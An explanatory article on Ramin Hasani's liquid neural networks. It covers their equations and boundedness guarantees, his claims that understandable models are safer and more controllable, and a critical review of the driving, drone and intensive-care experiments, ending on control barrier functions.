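# Ramin Hasani on controllability, reliability and safety in AI systems

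## Who is Ramin Hasani, and what is a liquid neural network?

Ramin Hasani is a machine learning scientist, a co-inventor of liquid neural networks and the chief executive of Liquid AI, a company that builds small AI models for phones, cars and other devices. A liquid neural network is a small artificial neural network whose neurons follow differential equations, which engineers use to describe how physical systems change over time. Hasani argues that AI is easier to understand and control when it consists of compact parts with known mathematics.

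Hasani earned his first degree, in electrical engineering, at Ferdowsi University of Mashhad in Iran in 2012 and a master's at the Politecnico di Milano in 2015, according to the biography accompanying Hasani and Rus's talk *Liquid Neural Networks* (2021). He finished his doctorate at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, in 2020 with a thesis on recurrent networks for controlling machines, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020). Radu Grosu advised him in Vienna. His second adviser was Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CSAIL) and whose group he joined as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2023 he founded Liquid AI with Rus; Mathias Lechner, his research partner since about 2015; and Alexander Amini, a co-author from MIT.

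An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple, linked units called neurons. An ordinary neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights are parameters, which are numbers learned during training. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. A recurrent network also keeps a state, a set of numbers that it carries from one moment to the next, which suits it to sequences such as video or a patient's heart rate.

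Most recurrent networks update their state in separate steps. In a continuous-time network, the state changes smoothly, and a differential equation gives its rate of change at every instant. This makes it easier to handle measurements that arrive at irregular intervals. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and recurrent networks, also describes this advantage. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*, Lechner explains that such a model can describe what is happening at 0.53 or 2.14 seconds, while a stepwise model has values only at one, two or three seconds.

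### From the worm to the equation

Hasani and Lechner started from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. When they began, it was the only animal whose entire nervous system biologists had mapped, Hasani said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, a podcast interview from mid-2026. It also controlled its body with far fewer cells than the neural networks that then steered robots. The worm also suited them technically because the voltage of its neurons rises and falls smoothly rather than in all-or-nothing pulses. Standard training depends on smoothness because it calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error. Equations for the worm's neurons could therefore be used in ordinary training software without distorting the biology much.

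What the researchers borrowed was mainly the way one cell acts on another, and Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, call the link to biology a loose one. They begin with a leaky cell, a model that goes back to the physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907:

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Here x is the neuron's state, roughly its voltage, and dx/dt is the speed at which the state changes. The time constant τ (tau), in seconds, measures how slowly the state leaks away, and S is the signal that comes in through the synapses, the connections from other neurons and from the input. The next step is to give the synapse a target level, A, and to let its push weaken as the neuron approaches that level, so that S = f(A − x). Substituting this into the first line gives the liquid time-constant equation:

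dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

A small neural network computes the factor f from the current input and the current states of the neurons. The network's weights, τ and A are parameters. Because f is added to 1/τ, it affects both how fast the neuron responds and the value its state moves toward. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf), and "liquid" refers to the way it changes with f.

If a neuron has τ = 1 second and its input makes f zero, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x. The state then decays towards zero with a response time of 1 second, covering about 63 per cent of the distance in that time. If the input raises f to 4, the equation becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4A, and the response time falls to 0.2 seconds. The state now settles at x = 0.8A, where dx/dt is zero. Starting from zero, it reaches about half of A after 0.2 seconds and is within 1 per cent of that settled value after 1 second.

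In an older continuous-time network, with the equation dx/dt = −x/τ + f, the same change of input would change the resting value but leave the response time at 1 second. A liquid neuron can respond quickly when its input raises f and slowly when it does not, and responding slowly averages out brief flickers. In a driving network that Hasani and Rus showed in their talk, one neuron's response speed varied with the steering angle, although nobody had programmed it to.

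Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in their survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, that the LSTM, a standard recurrent network from the 1990s, also has adaptive time constants, though its inventors did not describe it that way. An LSTM has a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the memory is kept at each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a gate of 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of 1 second and a gate of 0.5 to one of 0.2 seconds, the same two speeds as in the example above. A variable time constant alone therefore does not set liquid networks apart. In the view of Razzaq and colleagues, liquid networks add an equation in which the time constant is a separate quantity, which makes the behaviour easier to analyse.

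Counting neurons also makes these networks sound smaller than they are, because each synapse has its own parameters. The best-known driving network is tiny by any current standard, but it had 253 synapses as well as its 19 neurons, plus the layers that processed the camera image. Hasani's rule of thumb in the 2026 interview was seven parameters per neuron, which would give this network 133 parameters, fewer than one per synapse.

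### What the boundedness theorem guarantees

Hasani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a liquid neuron's effective time constant and state stay within fixed limits however extreme its input becomes. Without such limits, a system whose speed depends on its input might run out of control. The effective time constant stays between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is a positive weight that caps f. The state stays between the smallest and largest of zero and the synapses' A values. With τ = 1 second, W = 5 and one synapse with a positive A, the effective time constant stays between about 0.17 seconds and 1 second, and the state stays between 0 and A.

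This follows from the equation. When the state reaches A, the synapse's push, f(A − x), is zero, while the leak still pulls the state down, so it cannot rise any further. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the range.

The proof assumes that f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, multiplied by the positive weight W. It also requires the state to start inside the range. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to choose f to fit the first assumption, because the same paper allows other curves, including the hyperbolic tangent, which can go negative. If τ is 2 seconds and the input holds f at −1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.5x − A, and with a positive A the state of a neuron that starts at zero falls without limit.

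Under those conditions the result holds, and it follows from the form of the equation rather than the training data. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado who had been an external reviewer of Hasani's thesis, told Quanta Magazine that stability is "baked into these systems by their sheer structure". But the theorem only limits the size of the numbers inside the network. It doesn't guarantee that they are correct, so a steering command can stay within its range and still take the car off the road.

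### The closed-form network

The original networks were slow. Since f depends on the changing states of other neurons, the researchers had no formula for the state at a later time, and a program called a solver had to approximate it in small steps. In the example with f = 4, starting from zero, one step of 0.1 seconds with the team's own solver gives 0.27A, while the exact answer is about 0.31A. Two steps of 0.05 seconds give 0.29A. Smaller steps are more accurate but require more computation, and the solver has to do it for every neuron at every moment. In 2020, Hasani and colleagues acknowledged the time and memory this took, and that the networks were weak at linking events far apart in a sequence.

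A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the answer in one calculation. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, a paper that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2022, derived an approximate one for the simplest case: one neuron with one input and no connection back to itself. They first altered the equation. Writing w for 1/τ, they added a term wA, which makes it symmetrical:

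dx/dt = −(w + f)(x − A)

Now the distance between x and A simply shrinks at the rate w + f. To find x at time t one still has to add up f over the whole history of the input, and for an arbitrary input no formula does that. The team replaced the sum with the present value of f multiplied by the elapsed time, and put in a correction factor, which is f computed for the input I with its sign reversed:

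x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A) · e^(−[w + f(I)]t) · f(−I) + A

They proved that the error is never more than e^(−wt) times the starting distance from A. With w = 1, the error after three seconds is at most 5 per cent of that distance.

This bound compares the formula with the altered equation, not the original. In the worked example, the original neuron settles at 0.8A and the altered one at A, so the gap never closes. The evidence that the change does little harm in practice is empirical. Hasani and colleagues tested the formula on the trained 19-neuron driving network, where it followed the solver's result for the output neuron with a mean squared error of 0.006. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one network on one task.

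The network that they then built for general use moves further away from the biology. The exponential in the formula dies out so fast that it starves the training process of signal, so the team put a sigmoid, σ, in its place and replaced the constants with two more small neural networks, g and h:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

The state is now a blend of g and h, with f and the elapsed time t setting the proportions. The 2020 theorem does not apply, because the state no longer solves the equation that the theorem covered. But the blend always lies between g and h, so the state stays bounded as long as they do.

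The gain in speed is large, but its size depends on the comparison. According to the paper's abstract, it is one to five orders of magnitude over networks that need solvers. The gain over the original liquid network is smaller. On three of the paper's tasks, a pass through the training data took roughly a quarter to a tenth as long. Razzaq and colleagues note that errors in closed-form approximations grow as the underlying behaviour becomes more nonlinear. They credit later work by Cantini and colleagues with an exact closed form that a computer can evaluate to any precision.

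Removing the solver left other obstacles to scaling. In the 2026 interview, Hasani said that even closed-form networks have to compute their steps one after another, which wastes parallel hardware, and he estimated that they could scale to perhaps 1 to 10 million neurons. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes how the company's commercial liquid foundation models mostly use convolutions and attention instead.

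### Adapting without learning

Early coverage gave many readers the impression that a liquid network keeps learning after deployment. An MIT news article, *“Liquid” machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (Ackerman, 2021), described a network that "learns on the job, not just during its training phase". Two years later, Rus told Quanta Magazine that liquid networks can change their underlying equations in response to input. She then specified that what changes is how quickly the neurons respond, but the first half of her remark is easier to remember.

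Hasani has said that liquid networks do not learn continually, which he defined for The Cognitive Revolution as when a system keeps retuning its parameters as new data come in. Their parameters stay fixed after training, as in most neural networks, and only their dynamics respond to the input.

The worked example shows the difference. When f goes from 0 to 4, the neuron becomes five times faster, yet τ, A and the weights inside f are the same numbers as before. Feed in the same input again from the same starting state and the neuron will trace the same path. (Quanta's article calls the exchange of signals between neurons probabilistic, but the equation contains no random term.)

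Hasani gave the example of a car in sudden rain. Drops on the camera add noise to the image although the road has not changed, and a conventional network that was not trained on rain may make mistakes. He said a liquid network is more adaptable because it filters out the rapid disturbance. Experiments would have to show whether it does so on a real road, but even then it would be using a filter acquired in training, without having learned anything about rain. Its parameters stay fixed after training. This helps safety because the parameters engineers test are the ones used on the road, but it also means that if the car handles the first storm badly, the network will enter the second with the same parameters.

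## Why does Hasani think his models are safer and easier to control?

Hasani thinks people can control a machine when they understand the mathematics inside it, and that engineers understand the mathematics of liquid networks. He was working on interpretability before he had a company to promote. His doctoral thesis had "interpretable" in its title, and the biography for his joint talk with Rus lists interpretable learning and decision-making for robots as his main research focus at MIT.

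### His public statements since 2023

Liquid AI (2023) promised "capable, private, and reliable" models in its launch announcement of 6 December. Hasani told TechCrunch that the "accountability and safety of large AI models is of paramount importance", a remark that MIT News reprinted. In the same remark, he described the company's models as more reliable and explainable but gave no reason.

Hasani told a podcast in April 2024 that people can fully explain a physical model but not a statistical one, according to an automated summary, Recall's *Liquid AI's Ramin Hasani on liquid neural networks, AI advancement* (2024). He also blamed commercial incentives, because companies earn money by releasing AI quickly, not by explaining it. In an October 2024 TED talk, *How a worm could save humanity from bad AI*, he argued that AI is hard to regulate because nobody understands it, and that "doomsday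 kind of scenarios" come from scaling up a technology that people do not understand. He said that with liquid networks, engineers can "pinpoint which part of the system is responsible for what", so they can make the system larger and "never let it go rogue".

His fullest account is in a podcast interview from early 2025, Info-Tech Research Group's *CEO of Liquid AI Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing the Future of AI*. Engineers use control theory to design engines, aircraft and autopilots, he said, drawing on about 200 years of knowledge. By contrast, he described transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models, as black boxes. Researchers who want to understand a transformer have to open it up afterwards and study it neuron by neuron, which he considered ad hoc and very complicated at scale.

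He called his alternative "white box intelligence". He said he can pause a model's training, copy the model, examine each layer as a controller and use what he learns to "direct the behavior of the system". If the finished model makes a mistake, engineers can trace the error to its cause. He expected people to let AI take more and more actions in the real world, and he wanted such systems to be "100% controlled by us", which he thought possible only with a white box.

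Hasani made these claims about Liquid AI's commercial foundation models as well as the small networks. In the same interview, though, he said that small models in general were not yet reliable enough for jobs such as summarising documents on a phone, so engineers still had to make them reliable, whatever mathematics they started from.

In an undated interview, McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, he told business readers that his company's way of designing models gives them "more control, certainty, and reliability". His example was a car that its driver can talk to. He said a critical safety feature cannot depend on a distant data centre because the connection may fail, so the model has to run inside the car. This is a good reason to prefer a small model, but it has nothing to do with understanding the model, since a small black box would also work without a connection.

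Hasani also told McKinsey that the world needs larger and more elaborate AI systems to discover new science, without saying that people should understand them first. He conceded to BBC Science Focus, in *This tiny worm’s brain could transform artificial intelligence. Here’s how*, that such discoveries will still come from giant models. This complicates his TED argument, because if giant models are the ones people fear, a well-understood small model removes the danger only where it replaces a giant one.

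By 2026 his emphasis had moved towards efficiency. In *Rethinking AI from Silicon to Systems* (2026), the chip maker AMD, an investor in Liquid AI, described a conversation in which he talked about battery life, delays and where models should run. AMD, not Hasani, adds that local AI gives users "greater control" over which data leave a device, and that point is about privacy. A few months later he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was a techno-optimist and wanted people to respond to AI with curiosity instead of fear.

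### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements up to 2025 amount to this:

1. People can keep a powerful system under control only if its designers understand it.
2. Nobody understands the large models that dominate AI, so scaling them up is dangerous.
3. Liquid models consist of equations that engineers know how to analyse, using control theory.
4. Designers who understand a model's equations understand the model.
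5. Designers therefore understand liquid models, and can correct them and scale them up without losing control.

Hasani does not spell out the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it.

Hasani uses the analogy of an airliner's autopilot. Passengers trust it, although few could explain how it works, because they know that engineers understand it and have tested it. The analogy is fair in showing that it is enough for a few competent people to understand a system, but it has a limit. The engineers who design a conventional autopilot choose its inputs, such as altitude and airspeed, and specify in advance what the aircraft should do when they change. In a driving network that learns from camera images, training determines which patterns of pixels matter.

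Even a simple, fully specified controller can cause fatal accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Engineers could read the simple rule the software followed, but they had misjudged how it would behave with a bad sensor and a surprised crew. The aftermath supports Hasani on another point, because knowing how the software worked made it much easier to repair. Investigators could trace the fault, and Boeing could change the rule so that it compared two sensors.

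### Four meanings of "safe"

Hasani moves between several claims that need different evidence. The car that works without a network connection is an example of reliability, which means doing the job properly and consistently. Pinpointing the part responsible for a decision is explainability. Pausing training to redirect a model is steerability, the designers' power to change what the system does. The promise that the system will never go rogue is about safety from catastrophe.

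A system can have one of these properties without the others. A guide dog is reliable even though its trainer cannot trace its decisions through its brain. A program that brakes whenever the camera image gets darker is easy to explain but unreliable, because it will stop the car at the entrance to every tunnel. Companies routinely steer large language models by training them further, without being able to say exactly what has changed inside. A cruise missile can be reliable, explainable and steerable and still kill people.

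So a test drive can support the claim of reliability without supporting the other three. To support explainability, researchers would have to show that people who study a network's internals can predict what it will do in an untested situation. To support steerability, they would have to change something inside the network and get the intended change in behaviour without making anything else worse.

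By "control", Hasani means the designers' power over the network. The term is different in control theory, where a system is controllable if its inputs can drive it to any chosen state. A liquid neuron doesn't meet that definition because, by the boundedness theorem, no input can push its state outside a fixed range. That limit is good for safety. A driving network's inputs also come from the road, so strict controllability would measure how much power the surroundings have over the network.

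### From known neurons to a known network

The problem with the fourth step is that engineers already know the equations of the models Hasani calls black boxes. The arithmetic of an ordinary artificial neuron is simpler than anything in a liquid network. Hasani himself praised this simplicity when he told Info-Tech Research Group that transformers consist of matrix multiplication and asked, "what can be more elegant than that?" People still call transformers black boxes because they know these operations but not what a network has learned to do with them, which depends on its parameters.

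In an imaginary driving network, a single liquid neuron controls left turns. A state of 0 means straight ahead and a state of 1 means the wheel is turned fully to the left. τ is 1 second and A is 1. In the training films, every left bend happens to have a row of trees beside it, and the network learns to raise f from 0 to 4 when it detects the trees. On those bends the state rises to 0.8 and the network steers well. On a bend without trees, f and the state both stay at 0 and the car goes straight on. On a straight road lined with trees, the state passes 0.5 within 0.2 seconds and the car swerves left. In all these cases the neuron follows its equation, and its state stays within the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem guarantees.

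An engineer who studied only the equation would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in what f responds to. In a network that drives by camera, f depends on ordinary image-processing layers that learned their own features. The equation specifies how the neuron will react to a signal, but not whether that signal represents the edge of the road or a shadow.

Connections between neurons add behaviour that no neuron has alone. The simplest example is a neuron with a connection back to itself. Suppose this connection contributes almost nothing to f while the state is below 0.5, and 4 when the state is above it. (A steep sigmoid does this, so the boundedness theorem still applies.) If the neuron starts at 0 and nothing else happens, it stays there. Now a glint of sunlight raises f to 4 for a quarter of a second. The state climbs past 0.5, and after the glint has gone, the neuron's own connection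 keeps f at 4, so the state settles at 0.8. The same camera image can now produce either straight driving or a hard left turn, depending on what happened a few seconds ago. Memory of this sort is often useful, but here it would steer the car off the road.

Nielson, who hosted the Info-Tech interview, compared a liquid model to the transparent body of the worm, in which researchers can see everything. The comparison also suggests a limit he may not have intended, that seeing a system's parts is not enough to explain its behaviour. Biologists have had the worm's wiring map for decades and are still working out how the wiring produces its behaviour.

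### What known equations do make easier

A defender of Hasani could reply that the last example supports him. Anyone who knows the equation and the parameters can find the trap by hand, by setting dx/dt to zero and solving for x, which gives the two resting points. With 19 neurons there are 19 equations to solve together, which requires a computer but is still manageable.

Hasani did not describe how he examines a layer as a controller, but he probably means something close to what control engineers do. They usually pick a situation, find the states in which the system would come to rest, and work out whether a small push away from each one dies out or grows. For a single liquid neuron with no connection to itself, the push dies out at a pace set by the effective time constant. For a whole network, engineers calculate how strongly each neuron's state affects how fast every other neuron's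 state changes. These numbers form a table called the Jacobian matrix, and its eigenvalues show whether small disturbances will fade.

This way, they can find out whether the steering will oscillate, how fast it recovers from a burst of noise and, with related methods, which commands a given range of inputs can produce. These are some of the most important questions for machines that move, and they are much easier to answer for a network with few neurons and known limits. It would be harder to get comparable guarantees for a network with millions of neurons.

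However, the method also works on ordinary recurrent networks. In their 2013 paper *Opening the Black Box*, David Sussillo and Omri Barak used it to work out how such networks had solved simple tasks. The method works largely because a network is small and has smooth dynamics, and other designs can have both properties. It also would not catch the network that steers by trees, because that network is stable. To find that problem, somebody would have to test the network on a road without trees or find out what its image layers detect.

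In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a broader case for building models that people can understand from the start. She argued that an explanation added to a black box afterwards is a simpler model of it, and must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. A judge or doctor who relies on the explanation cannot tell whether it matches the black box in the case at hand.

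Rudin also disputed the belief that understandable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is a model of three short rules that uses only a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret. She argued that a simple model often does as well as a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as these.

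Rudin's argument supports Hasani's recommendation to design models to be understandable instead of trying to explain them later. It gives less support to the claim that liquid networks already meet that standard. A person can apply her three rules to a defendant and see why they gave the answer they did, but nobody can do that with a list of synapse weights and a camera image, even if every weight belongs to a sound equation. A 19-neuron network is at least small enough for researchers to study each neuron and form a testable theory of what it does.

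That advantage comes from the network's small size, and it shrinks as the network grows. A person looking at one synapse per second could get through all 253 in the driving network in just over four minutes. At the same rate, it would take about 32 years to look at every parameter in a billion-parameter model, the size that Liquid AI sells for phones and laptops.

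## What do the driving, drone and medical experiments show?

The experiments behind Hasani's claims date mostly from 2020 to 2023, before Liquid AI released its first models. He and his colleagues in Vienna and at MIT trained small liquid networks to keep a car in its lane, to fly drones to a target and to predict deaths in intensive care.

### Steering a car with 19 neurons

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built the 19-neuron driving network in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). A neural circuit policy is a sparsely connected network of liquid neurons in four layers, a layout the team took from the worm. An ordinary image network first reduces each camera frame to 32 numbers, which the 19 neurons turn into a steering command.

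The image network is by far the larger part of the system. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) gives 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole system. The 19 liquid neurons account for roughly a thousand of these, at three or four parameters per synapse. Understanding every liquid neuron would therefore leave almost 99 per cent of the parameters unexplained.

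The team compared the system with a convolutional network that has no memory, an LSTM, and a continuous-time network whose neurons have fixed response times. According to Synced (2020), a technology news site, the errors on recorded drives were similar, although the liquid system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network. The LSTM did best on these recordings.

The networks then steered a real car around a private track while Lechner and colleagues added random noise to the camera images, at three strengths, and counted crashes. They found that the LSTM no longer drove properly with this noise. Tests on recordings cannot detect this weakness, because the network's steering doesn't affect the next image. On the track, a small steering error changes the next image, and the network may soon receive images unlike any recorded by human drivers.

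The track test challenged the networks only with new noise, on a road they already knew. The team had trained them on a human driver's laps of the same track, because none of the networks it had trained on public roads, including the liquid one, drove well on the track. Lechner and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so a better-tuned LSTM might have coped.

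The team relied partly on attention maps for interpretability. These highlight the parts of an image that most strongly activate the image layers. Hasani told AIhub that the network concentrated on the kerb and the horizon, which is sensible for a driver. But the maps come from the image layers, not the liquid neurons, and they are a poor guide to what the system will do next. In a later drone study, an LSTM's image layers detected the target, but the drone still flew away from it.

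Hasani also said that the team could identify the role of every neuron in any driving decision. Lechner and colleagues plotted the activity of individual neurons against the steering angle, which is practical with only 19 neurons. But a neuron that is active during left turns does not necessarily cause them. A stronger test would hold the neuron's state fixed and check whether the steering changes as the plots suggest.

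In his thesis, Hasani defined interpretability broadly, to include whether a system achieves causality, fairness, robustness and trust, among other goals. By that definition, a network that stays on the road in heavy noise counts as more interpretable, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

### What "causal" means

A driving network has learned the right causes, in the ordinary sense, if it turns left because the road turns left and not because there are trees beside the road. In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues wanted to show that liquid networks can learn such causes from camera images.

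The work starts from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random factor. Researchers can use such a model to work out the effects of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one variable. Correlations alone are not enough for this. For example, people carry umbrellas on rainy days, but handing out umbrellas does not make it rain.

The paper's main theoretical result concerns dynamic causal models, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2003 and which researchers use to study how brain regions influence one another. In its simple form, such a model is

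dx/dt = (P + I·Q)x + R·I

Here, I is the input. P describes the fixed connections between the neurons, Q describes how the input changes those connections, and R is the direct effect of the input on the neurons' states. For a single liquid neuron with no connection to itself, differentiating the liquid equation gives Q = −f′ and R = f′A, where f′ is the slope of f with respect to the input. Q captures how the input affects the neuron's speed, and R captures how it pushes the neuron towards A.

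Vorbach and colleagues proved that a liquid network forms a dynamic causal model if f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. They used a standard theorem to show that the equation has only one solution from a given starting state, then derived the formulas for Q and R.

The imaginary neuron from the previous section, which steers left whenever it detects trees, can satisfy all of these conditions. Its f can be Lipschitz continuous, its equation has one solution, and Q and R exist. It is therefore a dynamic causal model, even though it steers by trees. Neither the equation nor the proof shows whether a network responds to the right input.

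The paper also argues that training leads liquid networks to the true causes of a task. It supports this with reasoning and experiments but does not prove it. If trees appear beside every left bend in the recordings and nowhere else, a network that steers by the trees makes no errors for training to correct.

The contrast with other networks is weaker than the paper's language suggests. Vorbach and colleagues describe LSTMs as not causal because LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models from which to construct a proof, but the lack of a proof leaves open whether LSTMs are causal. An LSTM's forget gate also lets the input change how fast the memory fades, which is the kind of effect Q measures.

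Rus has called liquid networks "provably causal". This is accurate if it means that their equations have the form of a dynamic causal model. Most listeners would probably think it means that a trained network provably bases its decisions on the right things, which nobody proved here.

### Drones in a simulator

Vorbach and colleagues tested a neural circuit policy and four other designs in a photorealistic flight simulator. The networks learned by imitating flights that a path-planning program had produced in clear weather. Each then flew 50 times in each condition, including fog and rain, which were absent from training.

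In clear weather, the liquid network reached a stationary target on 48 per cent of its flights, compared with 40 per cent for the CT-GRU, another continuous-time network, and 24 per cent for the LSTM. In heavy rain, the liquid network succeeded on 60 per cent of flights, the CT-GRU on 32 per cent and the LSTM on 4 per cent. The hardest task was following a series of markers. The liquid network completed it on 30 per cent of flights, and no other design exceeded 4 per cent.

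The liquid network came first in eight of the ten conditions. The LSTM beat it at chasing a moving target in fog, by 62 per cent to 52 per cent, and the CT-GRU beat it at reaching a stationary target in light rain, by 60 per cent to 52 per cent. With 50 flights per condition, gaps of this size can easily arise by chance. Chance may also explain why the liquid network did better in heavy rain than in clear weather, but it is much less likely to explain a gap of 60 per cent to 4 per cent.

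How closely a network matched recorded data was again a poor guide to how well it flew. On the marker-following task, a network called ODE-RNN matched the recorded forest flights most closely, yet it completed only two of its 50 flights. Even the best network in this study failed more often than it succeeded at reaching a stationary target in clear weather, so the experiments compare designs but do not demonstrate a safe drone.

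### Drones outdoors

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, trained six recurrent or similar networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a real drone towards targets in a wood. Each network received 128 numbers per frame from an image network of the same design. For the main test, the team placed the drone about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the image for 10 seconds.

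The table gives the percentage of successful flights out of the 40 each network made in each place. The patio also had other chairs in view, some of them red.

| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form liquid network | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Neural circuit policy (liquid) | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN (continuous-time) | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
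| GRU-ODE (continuous-time) | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closed-form network substantially outperformed the LSTM. On the patio it succeeded on 27 flights and the LSTM on 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. From 20 metres, twice the usual training distance, it reached the chair on nine of ten attempts, while the LSTM failed every time. From 30 metres the closed-form network succeeded on two of ten. On a course of three chairs with distracting objects around them, it completed 14 of 20 runs (70 per cent), compared with 30 per cent for the LSTM.

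The neural circuit policy had more mixed results. It succeeded on 23 flights on the lawn, two fewer than the LSTM. The paper's abstract describes this level of robustness as exclusive to both forms of liquid network, but only the closed-form network had a clear advantage on the lawn.

This pattern fits poorly with the causal explanation. The 2021 proof covers the differential equation that the neural circuit policy uses. The closed-form network replaces that equation with a different formula. If the proof explained the robustness, the neural circuit policy should have done at least as well outdoors as the closed-form network. Hasani and colleagues speculated that inferring causality might be easier from networks based on differential equations than from the closed form. Chahine and colleagues also suggest that liquid networks help the image layers in front of them learn better features during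 training, which could be true whether or not the causal explanation is correct.

Some of the system's abilities came from parts other than the neural network. On the course of three chairs, a hand-written rule decided when the drone had reached a chair and then flew it upwards to look for the next one. The network sent its commands to the manufacturer's flight controller, which set the rotor speeds. The paper calls this controller a black box. For each design, the team selected the version with the lowest error on recorded data, so repeated flights cannot show how much the results would vary if the same design were retrained.

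All the competitors were compact networks. Chahine and colleagues accept that large models can generalise impressively, but excluded them because they need too much computation for a drone. That is a fair choice for a drone, but it means the study cannot show that liquid networks are more robust than large models.

### Why a new place is evidence but not proof

These networks had already trained on images from summer, autumn and winter, so a change of season alone was not entirely new to them, but the lawn and the patio were new.

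A network that had learned to fly towards any large red patch would do well in the wood in every season, and just as well on the lawn, without having learned anything about chairs. Success on the lawn is evidence against other shortcuts, such as steering by the pattern of tree trunks, because those would fail there. The patio is a better test because its other red chairs would mislead a network that followed colour alone. The closed-form network's success rate fell from 90 per cent on the lawn to 67.5 per cent on the patio, although the patio differed in other ways too.

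Testing a network in a new setting can rule out only the shortcuts that fail there. Varied tests are therefore valuable, and the drone study has more of them than most, but no number of successful flights proves that a network relies on the right causes. Changing one thing at a time, such as replacing the chair with a red box, would be more informative. The team came close to this when it rotated the chair and covered half of it with a black curtain. The curtain reduced the closed-form network's success rate by about 30 per cent and the LSTM's by about 60 per cent, while the neural circuit policy did slightly better than before.

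Hasani co-authored all these studies. He also co-authored a later one, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, in which Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks on simulated indoor flights and then flew them outdoors. It extends the earlier finding to a bigger change of setting, but it comes from the same group. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the 2023 results remarkable in an article that Robohub published, and said they would matter "if these results are confirmed in other experiments". Lomuscio was not a complete outsider, because he and Hasani had written a paper on circuit modelling together in 2017.

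Other roboticists have been cautious about this work. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) says that research on causal navigation, including work with continuous-time networks, has shown the value of causal reasoning. But it objects that most of the tests were in simulation, and that the causal parts usually serve training or offline decisions and do not adapt the robot's behaviour as it moves. The outdoor drone flights answer the first criticism, but the second is harder to dismiss because a liquid network's parameters stay fixed in flight.

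### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The medical evidence is more limited. Hasani and colleagues tested the closed-form network on a public benchmark from 2012, with records of 8,000 intensive-care patients. The network had to use measurements from the first 48 hours after admission to predict which patients would die. Only some of the 37 possible measurements were available at any given time, and continuous-time networks suit such irregular data.

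The score was the area under the curve, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5. The closed-form network performed "competitively" with the other models, in the paper's word, but it trained 160 times faster than the ODE-RNN and on average three times faster than advanced gated networks such as LSTMs.

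The test used old records, so no doctor acted on the predictions and no patient's treatment changed. The paper reports no use in a hospital. A good score would not have shown that the network was safe to use. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Fewer of these patients died because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so a doctor who sent them home because of the prediction could have killed them. Anyone who claims that a liquid network has learned causal relationships in medicine would have to rule out this kind of mistake.

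### Adding a guarantee with BarrierNet

Success rates are not guarantees, and Hasani's own group looked for guarantees in a separate safety layer. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, used control barrier functions, an established tool of control theory. An engineer writes a function b that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The controller must then satisfy

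db/dt ≥ −αb

where α is a positive rate constant. The safety margin b may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so it never falls below zero.

If a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another, b is the distance between them minus 10. At 30 metres, b is 20. If α is 0.5 per second, b may fall by at most 0.5 × 20, or 10, metres per second, which is also the limit on the closing speed. The limit falls to 5 metres per second at 20 metres, 1 at 12 metres and zero at 10 metres. A car that started 30 metres behind and always closed at the limit would be 17.4 metres behind after two seconds and 12.7 metres behind after four, and would never reach 10.

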